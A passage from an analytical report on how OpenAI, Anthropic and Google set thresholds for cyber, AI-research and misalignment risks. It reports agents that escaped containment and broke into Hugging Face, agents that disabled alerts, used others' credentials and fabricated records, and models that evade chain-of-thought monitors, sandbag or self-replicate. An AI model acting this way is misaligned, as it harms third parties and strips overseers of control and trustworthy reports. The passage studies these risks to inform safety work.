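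OpenAI therefore made a cautious judgement from incomplete evidence. If it had waited for proof that Astra could break into many fully hardened systems, it might have released the model with weaker protection.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

At the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest.

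On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, for risky actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was on hold.

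The same post described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI later linked that pause to a different event, the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents other than Astra. The large training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. By the time it designated the model Critical, it had already judged the safeguards good enough for release. As far as the public record shows, a complete halt therefore never took effect.

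OpenAI can reasonably argue that it fulfilled the rule's purpose. It slowed down before it was sure, accepted long delays to its research, and restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. It also estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

Outsiders can't fully check that argument. The 2025 framework includes a written standard for safeguards at High but none for Critical, so outsiders have nothing to compare OpenAI's measures with. The detailed safeguards report on Astra is internal, and the system card only summarizes it. The framework also lets OpenAI delay the duty to halt for as long as it considers the evidence uncertain. A rule that applied once OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical would have taken effect more than three weeks earlier.

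### Why a period without disaster would prove little

When Astra launched, the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) recorded no actual harm from the model. Even a much longer period without a catastrophe would not show that OpenAI had set the Critical threshold too low, because most users can't use the abilities that put Astra at that threshold.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version can do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, and that OpenAI has blocked the creation of exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit under normal settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. Four outside teams looked for ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria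 for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it says it has dealt with.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra without safeguards would create a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that the safeguards remove 90% of that risk. The chance of three months without a catastrophe would be about 97% without the safeguards, 99.7% with them, and 100% if the model were harmless, so nobody could tell these cases apart by waiting three months.

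Controlled tests would be more informative. If skilled teams using Astra without safeguards repeatedly failed to do serious damage to realistic copies of a power grid or a bank's network, reaching the Critical threshold would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. If someone released a freely downloadable model with Astra's abilities, several years without a major attack would also be real evidence, because the model's developer could no longer block or monitor its use.

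None of this would confirm or refute the claim that a catastrophe requires Critical capability. Refuting it would require a model below Critical to enable one actor to cause a catastrophe, or to come close in a realistic test. A smaller theft or a temporary shutdown would not be enough.

### What weaker models have done

The best-known case of real misuse came before OpenAI had rated any model High for cybersecurity. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

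This case is evidence against a strict reading of OpenAI's High threshold. A model that can do most of the work in a campaign against 30 organisations has already eased a bottleneck, even though people still choose the targets and approve the main steps. Nobody rated that version of Claude against OpenAI's definition, so the case doesn't directly refute the claim, but it shows that attackers can benefit from a model well before it automates an entire operation.

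The espionage campaign also did far less harm than any of the frameworks is meant to prevent. It killed nobody and did not disrupt essential services. The case therefore lowers the plausible minimum capability for large-scale espionage, but it does not establish a minimum for catastrophe.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, suggest that the need for human direction has since fallen. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute reported success in 6 of 10.

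With only ten runs, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6. The more important result is that a model could complete the attack at all, four months before OpenAI designated Astra. A model may therefore be able to take over a weakly protected network without being able to defeat many hardened systems. But the simulation was easier than an attack on a well-run company, because no defenders were watching the network or trying to stop the intruder.

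Whether this could lead to a catastrophe depends on how well society protects its most important systems. If a hospital group or a water company has defences no better than those in the simulation, an attacker may not need anything as capable as Astra. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, which may exclude some of the systems whose failure would hurt the most people.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

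Models that find flaws can also help people fix them, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out. Google relies on a similar argument when it recommends only moderate security for models at its cyber level. It accepts that states with large resources might want to steal such a model, but it thinks stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

Defenders do have advantages. They know their own systems and can search for flaws before they release a product. A single fix can protect every customer who installs it. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and fixing flaws.

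The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere weakens the argument. Some industrial and medical equipment runs for years without an update. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into partly because some systems might still lack the fixes. ExploitBench consists of flaws that already have a fix, and Astra could exploit them all. Even allowing for what the model memorized in training, this result suggests that a published fix may help attackers before all users have installed it.

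The possibility that defenders gain as much from a model as attackers do also supports wide access for defenders better than it supports moderate security for the weights. Defenders don't need the weights, because they can use the model through its developer's monitored service. Google's concern about slowing innovation is still relevant, because security that slows research also delays better defensive tools. But the argument doesn't show that a stolen copy would be harmless, because a state that stole the weights could keep the flaws it found secret, and defenders might not know what to fix.

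Google's definition of its cyber level makes this disagreement hard to settle with tests. The level depends on additional expected harm, so whether a model reaches it depends partly on the world's defences. The same model could be above the level while a common flaw was unfixed and below it once the flaw was fixed. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the cyber level but not the level itself. Google's general statement that it could not rule out various thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show which cyber thresholds, if any, that model has reached.

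### Whether OpenAI set its thresholds too high

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high". It objects mainly to the word "automating" in the High threshold. A model might make human hackers much more effective long before it could replace them, and OpenAI could still place it below High. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which people and a model shared the work, gives this objection some support.

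The critique also argues that there is less reason to worry when a developer keeps a model on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model after clear misuse, and small attacks will probably come to light before large ones. This argument is good when applied to a model like Astra, which OpenAI monitors, but it doesn't apply if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A single attack that spreads by itself might also leave no time to react.

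Setting the High threshold too high would also delay other protections. Cybersecurity is the only category in which the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment at High, and it requires them before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI does this because a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that limit what it can do. A model that could already do this with a little human help might not count as High, and OpenAI could then use it internally without those safeguards.

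The public evidence supports the objection to OpenAI's High threshold more strongly than the objection to Critical. Models gave attackers substantial help before OpenAI rated any model High, so High is probably not the minimum for serious cybercrime or espionage. It may still be close to the minimum for severe harm as OpenAI defines it, because no known attack using a weaker model has come close to causing that much harm.

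The Critical threshold looked remote in April 2025, but OpenAI applied it to Astra less than 17 months later and has since applied it to two more models. That speed shows how fast the abilities improved, not that the threshold was low. If the threshold were too high, OpenAI would keep developing a dangerous model under the High standard when it should have stopped to decide what stronger protection the model needed. Weaker models would still have safeguards, because OpenAI requires them from High onwards.

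## Automated AI research: testing the claimed minimum

A model that speeds up AI research does no direct harm, but the three companies set thresholds for this ability because faster research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, including those covered by their weapons and cyberattack thresholds. Google treats the ability as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Anthropic takes a similar view. OpenAI worries that new risks would emerge faster than its staff could identify them, and that people might lose control of the system.

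The prerequisite claim is that, while models stay below the threshold, dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for developers to notice them and build safeguards in time. Whether this is true depends on how fast AI progresses and how fast people can build safeguards, but the thresholds specify only the speed of AI progress.

### What would meet each threshold

A model could reach one of these thresholds in seven ways. Some depend on what the model can do, which staff can test in advance, and others on how fast AI progress becomes, which nobody can observe until it has happened.

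| Threshold | What would meet it | Compared with | When staff could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | While they use the model |
| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Blank | In advance |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | 2024 | Afterwards |
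| Anthropic (ability) | Models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its current staff | In advance |
| Anthropic (speed) | Double the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | The rate it would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without significant AI help | Afterwards, or earlier by forecast |
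| Google, acceleration | AI progress that becomes substantially faster because of the model's use | Historical rates | Afterwards |
| Google, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI | Roughly the same total cost | In advance |

An ability test would give earlier warning but would be hard to run. To learn whether its models could replace the whole research staff, Anthropic would have to let them spend months choosing questions, running experiments and judging the results, and then compare their work with people's. OpenAI's framework sets no standard for when a research agent becomes "superhuman".

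Small differences in wording also affect which systems cross a threshold. A system that did all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff would meet Anthropic's ability test but not Google's. Google's phrase "any team" could mean every team or just one. If one is enough, a model that replaced a small team with narrow duties would cross the threshold long before it could run a whole laboratory.

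Google can partly avoid artificial tests by looking at how much its own research has sped up. It argues that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into getting its models to do AI research than Google does. This is a good reason to trust internal experience more for AI research than for biological weapons, where an attacker might try things that Google's testers did not. But this evidence arrives only as the acceleration happens.

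### The speeds on one scale

Anthropic illustrates its doubling test with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power to train a model and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", as if the developers had used nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Double the rate of progress means two years' worth in one, so the scale-up after a year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. In general:

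effective scale-up = 9^(speed × years)

| Speed | Test it corresponds to | Scale-up in four months | Scale-up in a year | Normal progress covered in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 2.1x | 9x | 4 months |
| Double | Anthropic | 4.3x | 81x | 8 months |
| Five times | OpenAI, Critical | 39x | About 59,000x | 20 months |

The ninefold figure is illustrative, and OpenAI's baseline may differ. OpenAI measures against the pace of progress in 2024. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at five times that pace. If OpenAI's normal scale-up in 2024 was fivefold a year, five times that speed would give about 15x in four months instead of 39x. Google's acceleration level can't be placed on the scale because Google doesn't quantify "substantially".

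OpenAI's speed test comes very late on this scale. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before the test was met, which would take a little over seven months at five times the normal speed. OpenAI doesn't say how many months "several" means, but even four months at that speed would equal 20 months of normal progress. Progress at three times the normal speed would never meet the test, although it would produce a 729-fold scale-up in a year.

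The ability test might stop such a model earlier. If it didn't, the model would need only the safeguards for High, which in this category are stronger security controls. OpenAI could then go through a threefold acceleration without its framework requiring it to halt.

The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare releases. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

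This proposal would replace an outcome with an ability that someone could test in advance. It is not ready for use, since METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nor would a long horizon on self-contained tasks show that a model could choose worthwhile research, so OpenAI would still need evidence of the model's effect on real projects.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

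Anthropic has published the most figures on automated AI research. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

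Neither figure measures how fast AI is improving. If Claude had finished its 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because Claude's work takes time and some of it may matter little. Code volume is an even weaker guide. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

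Also in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress. That same month, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer (Amodei, 2026). Both statements could be correct, because a few fast months are not a sustained trend.

Later evidence from METR suggests that Anthropic has moved closer to its threshold. In November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, according to METR. METR's researchers estimated that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

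Whether this amounts to a doubling depends on which rate it is compared with. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The new rate is then double the earlier one but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. Anthropic's test requires progress to double relative to both rates, and it concerns AI capabilities in aggregate, not certain tasks. On these numbers alone, Anthropic had come close without meeting the test. However, a doubling that the company expects would also count.

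OpenAI has made a more limited claim. In September, it announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

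An intern who needs that much help is probably less useful than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold. But a researcher could run many copies of the system at once, and the threshold concerns the total effect on researchers, not the skill of one copy. As of early December, OpenAI was not known to have announced that any of its models had reached High for self-improvement. In its August post on Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI listed self-improvement among the areas where models had advanced since 2023, but the level it announced was for cybersecurity.

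OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. AI could still be greatly accelerating research, since people could be setting the direction while AI does most of the work.

Google's statements are the hardest to compare with its thresholds. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, attributed Gemini's faster development to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Taken literally, his comments describe the kind of change that Google's acceleration level covers. However, unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he gave no figure for the effect, and that his remarks do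 not mean Gemini can develop its successor alone. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the acceleration is "substantial".

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-time speed-up is less dangerous than one that keeps growing. In a feedback loop, better models do better research, which produces still better models. But the loop can weaken, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work.

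Faster research shortens development times only if the speedup is larger than the growth in the work each new generation takes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each generation of AI models makes research 30% faster. Development times shrink if each generation also takes 20% more work than the one before, but grow if it takes 40% more.

| Extra work for each new generation | Next generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
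|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 months | 11.1 months | 10.2 months | 9.4 months |
| 40% | 12 months | 12.9 months | 13.9 months | 15.0 months |

A test of a model's research ability would give the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know how quickly research is getting harder and to separate AI's contribution from that of money, staff and chips.

Accounts of that contribution differ between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's estimate attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The difference may be real, or it may come from counting different things. For example, a new training method could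 count as a result of investment even if AI agents ran most of the experiments behind it.

Pachocki expects the loop to strengthen soon. He thinks AI could help discover improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, as early as 2027. Models might then advance faster than the methods people use to understand and supervise them.

Anthropic rewrote its speed test in July 2026 because of this problem. Its staff had asked what should happen if AI made progress much faster than it would have been without AI, but the overall rate still stayed constant or fell. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because other causes might keep offsetting AI's effect. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

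Anthropic excluded the case in which AI already does much of the research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds progress back. That makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold less convincing as the minimum capability a catastrophe needs. If the shortage ended, progress could speed up quickly without the models gaining any new abilities. The threshold would then give little time to prepare, unless Anthropic had forecast the change.

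Forecasts of where the loop leads vary widely, even among people who take it seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that METR's report led many forecasters to bring their predictions forward. He puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen, and says plans should also allow for slower progress.

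### Whether catastrophe requires full automation

Three of the seven tests require AI to match or surpass human researchers across most or all of their work. The speed tests require much less. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, AI would need to do half the work to double the speed of research, and four-fifths to make it five times as fast, as OpenAI's speed test requires.

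A smaller speed-up could also defeat the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests give warning of a dangerous ability 18 months before it would arrive at the normal rate of progress, and that the safeguards take 12 months to build.

| Speed of AI progress | Time until the ability arrives | Time left after the safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | None |
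| Double | 9 months | Safeguards are 3 months late |
| Five times | 3.6 months | Safeguards are more than 8 months late |

In this example, developers lose their whole margin at 1.5 times the normal speed, before Anthropic's test is met and long before OpenAI's speed test is. If the safeguards took 20 months to build, they would be late even at the normal speed. The minimum speed for catastrophe therefore depends on how prepared developers and society are, so no fixed multiple of the normal speed can define it.

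The best reply is that AI can speed up work on safeguards too. If it halved both times, the ability would arrive in 9 months and the safeguards would be ready in 6, which still leaves a three-month margin. Such a speedup is plausible for safeguards that are mainly software, such as programs that screen conversations, but less so for training inspectors, passing laws or installing fixes in old hospital equipment, because those depend on people and institutions that an AI developer can't speed up.

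OpenAI's High threshold offers some protection against a partial speed-up, since OpenAI intends it as an early milestone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges that this threshold is not too high and that models below it "aren't scary in this category". That seems reasonable for a model that helps a researcher less than a good engineer would. The problem is the wide gap between High and Critical, where the framework adds few requirements as research accelerates.

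Anthropic has begun to act on partial speed-ups separately from its threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a voluntary waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and a small first step. The rule applies to every such model, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that research has been fully automated.

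Fourteen days is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei's proposed law would require, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer badly inadequate. His reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a far more dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

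### Whether research ability or computing power is the limit

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, both to test new methods and to train the finished model. If a company replaced each researcher with a hundred copies of a model, most of the copies might be idle until chips became available.

Anthropic and Google both recognise this condition. Anthropic writes that AI could come to build its own successor "given enough compute". Google says that its automation level would be dangerous in the hands of an actor with adequate computing resources. Neither company says how much compute would be enough.

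Anthropic's illustration, in which half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, gives a rough idea of how much the limit matters. If automated research improved only the algorithms, while computing power for training went on growing threefold a year, an 81-fold scale-up in a year (double the normal speed) would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Five times the normal overall speed would require nine years of algorithmic progress in one. A model that doubled the speed of algorithmic research would raise the overall speed by only 50%.

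A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent a catastrophe even after a model has passed an ability test, but that would not show that a weaker model is safe.

Plentiful computing power raises a more serious problem for the thresholds. In the same illustration, if developers increased computing power ninefold a year instead of threefold, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast with no help from AI. A speedup of that size used up the whole margin for building safeguards in the earlier example. Anthropic doesn't count acceleration from more computing power or more staff, because it wants to detect a self-reinforcing process. But people building a safeguard face the same deadline whatever causes the acceleration. If Pachocki is right about OpenAI's progress in 2026, acceleration driven largely by investment is already happening.

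Computing power also affects who could use a stolen model. Google expects acceleration to come from models combined with tools and working methods, not from models alone. A criminal group with the weights but few chips and no research organisation would gain much less than a rival laboratory or a large state. The minimum capability for this route therefore depends partly on the organisation using the model, so testing the model alone can't fully measure it.

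### Whether current systems could be enough

Treating faster AI research as a route to catastrophe assumes that existing models are not dangerous enough by themselves. The help Mythos 5 could give expert weapons teams and Astra's success against hardened software cast doubt on that assumption. If it is wrong, a catastrophe might need only a capable attacker with fuller access to an existing model.

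There are also good reasons to doubt that view. Both models had clear weaknesses in the same rounds of testing, and nobody has shown that either can take an attacker through every step needed to cause a catastrophe. The warnings of an imminent AI takeover also depend on further progress. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose predictions thezvi reports, thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, but he bases this on very rapid progress over that time. He calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

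A model that does AI research could also sabotage it without speeding it up, a danger that comes from misalignment rather than acceleration. Models would also keep improving without acceleration. In Anthropic's illustration, progress at double the normal rate produces in one year an 81-fold scale-up that would normally take two. If a model at that level could cause a catastrophe, keeping research below the threshold would give developers one more year to prepare.

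## Misaligned systems: testing the claimed minimum

With weapons and cyberattacks, the companies mostly worry about a person using a model to do harm. A misaligned AI system could do harm that nobody asked for. The minimum capability for this route is whatever a system needs to cause a catastrophe while its developer is trying to prevent it, and the three companies describe that minimum differently.

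| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | None, but High in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Abilities | Moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Hacking skills | Understanding its own situation and getting round basic oversight |
| Circumstances | Heavy reliance on the system, and extensive access to sensitive assets | Large-scale use inside OpenAI | No additional mitigations |
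| Harm | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Loss of OpenAI's ability to track and reduce other risks | Human control significantly undermined |
| Standard of proof | The harm is plausible | The model reaches High | Google cannot rule the harm out |

### What each company assumes

Google defines situational awareness as a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it works in, and stealth as its ability to circumvent basic oversight. Google appears to assume that people would notice and stop a misaligned model that lacked these abilities. This assumption holds only if someone is watching the model and reacts before the damage is done.

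Google expects only significant harm at this level, but says misalignment may reach a severe scale at its two thresholds for automated AI research. It therefore claims that a model that can hide may do limited damage, while a catastrophe also requires a model that can greatly speed up AI development.

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use a system. A model that falls below it when used for homework help could exceed it when used as the main programmer at an AI company. Anthropic thinks the danger will at first be greatest inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. Later, the threshold might apply to systems in government.

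The sabotage need not be a catastrophe itself. For example, a model that hid a flaw in its successor's training might hurt nobody for years. Anthropic's minimum capability is therefore lower than it would be if an AI system had to seize power on its own. The model would still need some stealth, because Anthropic says irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed.

OpenAI has no tracked category for misaligned systems and leaves the relevant abilities in its Research Categories. It ties its misalignment safeguards to hacking skills because a model that escaped OpenAI's controls and could act alone for long periods might leave the company unable to manage any other risk.

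This reasoning fits a model that has to break out of a restricted environment better than one that the company has already given the access it needs. A model with mediocre hacking skills could still write misleading safety research without reaching OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework partly covers this case. For models at High or Critical in any tracked category, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

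OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, comes closer to setting a threshold. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. At the middle tier, a model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably reveal whether it is evading human control.

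### How propensity changes the claim

When a company assesses misuse, it can assume that somebody wants to do harm, then ask whether that person can get access to the model and whether the model would help. With misalignment, the harmful aim or reckless decision has to come from the model, so a model with every ability in the table would be harmless if it never tried to misuse them.

A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, because it would not try, or because the developer would catch it in time. OpenAI's framework suggests five kinds of argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and only one concerns a lack of ability. The others concern the model's values, its obedience to instructions, human and AI oversight, and limits on what the surrounding system allows it to do.

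The argument that a model would not try is hard to support with tests, because a rare tendency can matter when a company runs a model millions of times. If a model attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that it never does so in 10,000 test tasks. Testers would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If the company then gives the model 5 million tasks a week, it will make about 50 attempts in that time.

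A model's propensity to misbehave also doesn't rise steadily with its ability. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model was its best aligned so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with more important work.

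A model can cause trouble without a hidden plan. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it misread a user's request not to send Slack messages. The company's automated auditors have also found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. An agent trying only to complete its assignment could do any of these things.

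### What the stealth evaluations could show

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers' main argument for safety was that models were unable to scheme, meaning to knowingly and deceptively pursue an aim that conflicts with the developer's. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) built tests of two abilities that they believed a model must have before it can scheme, with eleven tests for situational awareness and five for stealth.

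Phuong and colleagues argue explicitly that successful scheming requires the abilities these tests measure. A model that fails the tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully in real use, so its developer does not need to know what it would prefer to do. They showed how to make this case for the Gemini models of the time. The approach is attractive because ability is easier to test than inclination.

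The argument has two weak points. A model might deliberately fail the tests, although one that could do this convincingly would already have some of the abilities being tested. The tests might also be harder than the real task. If a company barely monitors its agents, a model could escape notice without being good at hiding.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. thezvi, reviewing Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, highlights that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did. When it has a motive, it can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Defeating the monitoring makes it worse at hard tasks, and its reasoning is readable by default.

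Google can still use that loss of performance to argue for safety. If serious sabotage is a hard task, and a model has to reason openly to do hard tasks, monitors have a good chance of catching the sabotage. But this is a weaker claim than that the model cannot scheme, because it depends on the monitors working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "AI control" and considers deliberate underperformance even in its assessment of weapons risks.

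Situational awareness also weakens the evidence about propensity, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well in the test but not in real work. OpenAI found, however, that models that often reasoned about what a test was for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

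That result is encouraging about ordinary misbehaviour, but a developer can learn less from it about a model that waits for an unusual opportunity, since the real use OpenAI observed may never have included one. Google's threshold might therefore be most useful as a sign of when a developer should stop relying on simple behavioural tests, even if the model could not yet do much damage.

### Self-replication

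An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to shut down. To copy itself, it would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run them on, pay for those computers and keep the copies running.

The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025), which has 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the groups. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

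A model that succeeds on separate steps may still fail to complete the whole sequence. If it had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 41% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give somebody another chance to notice. A frontier model also needs expensive, specialised chips, which limits where a copy could run.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers only cases where the model causes severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread by hacking would therefore count under cybersecurity. This avoids double counting, but it leaves little in the research category, because a model would probably use hacking to survive outside its developer's control.

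*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI should track self-replication in its own right and should not defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, especially where autonomy is involved. The counterargument is that copying does no harm by itself. Anthropic withdrew its replication threshold in 2024 partly because the ability did not justify the safeguards attached to it. Even so, replication could turn a containable failure into a lasting one that a developer could not reverse by switching off its own servers.

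### Anthropic's assessments of sabotage

Anthropic has already applied its misalignment threshold to real models. In the April 2026 system card, it said this kind of risk applied to Mythos Preview and some earlier models, but it did not conclude that they were too dangerous to use. In February, it had rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models.

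The policy accounts for this result. While the danger is only plausible, Anthropic accepts a simple argument based largely on what the models cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, a developer should add evidence about how the model tends to behave, monitor the model and restrict what it can access inside the company.

The August Risk Report still begins its argument by claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model could work against its developer without leaving signs, several arguments for safety could fail together, because the developer would have less reason to trust records of the model's good behaviour and monitoring would offer less protection.

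Anthropic's policy addresses a version of this problem at its threshold for automated research. By then, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so Anthropic recommends considering whether the systems have manipulated key evidence. But a model could influence an assessment before it can replace a research team, so the same check would make sense earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

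The best evidence about misaligned action outside a test environment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that, without being asked to, the agents got out of the contained environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

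The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI then moved to contain them. It published a technical report in August, and METR published an independent investigation.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

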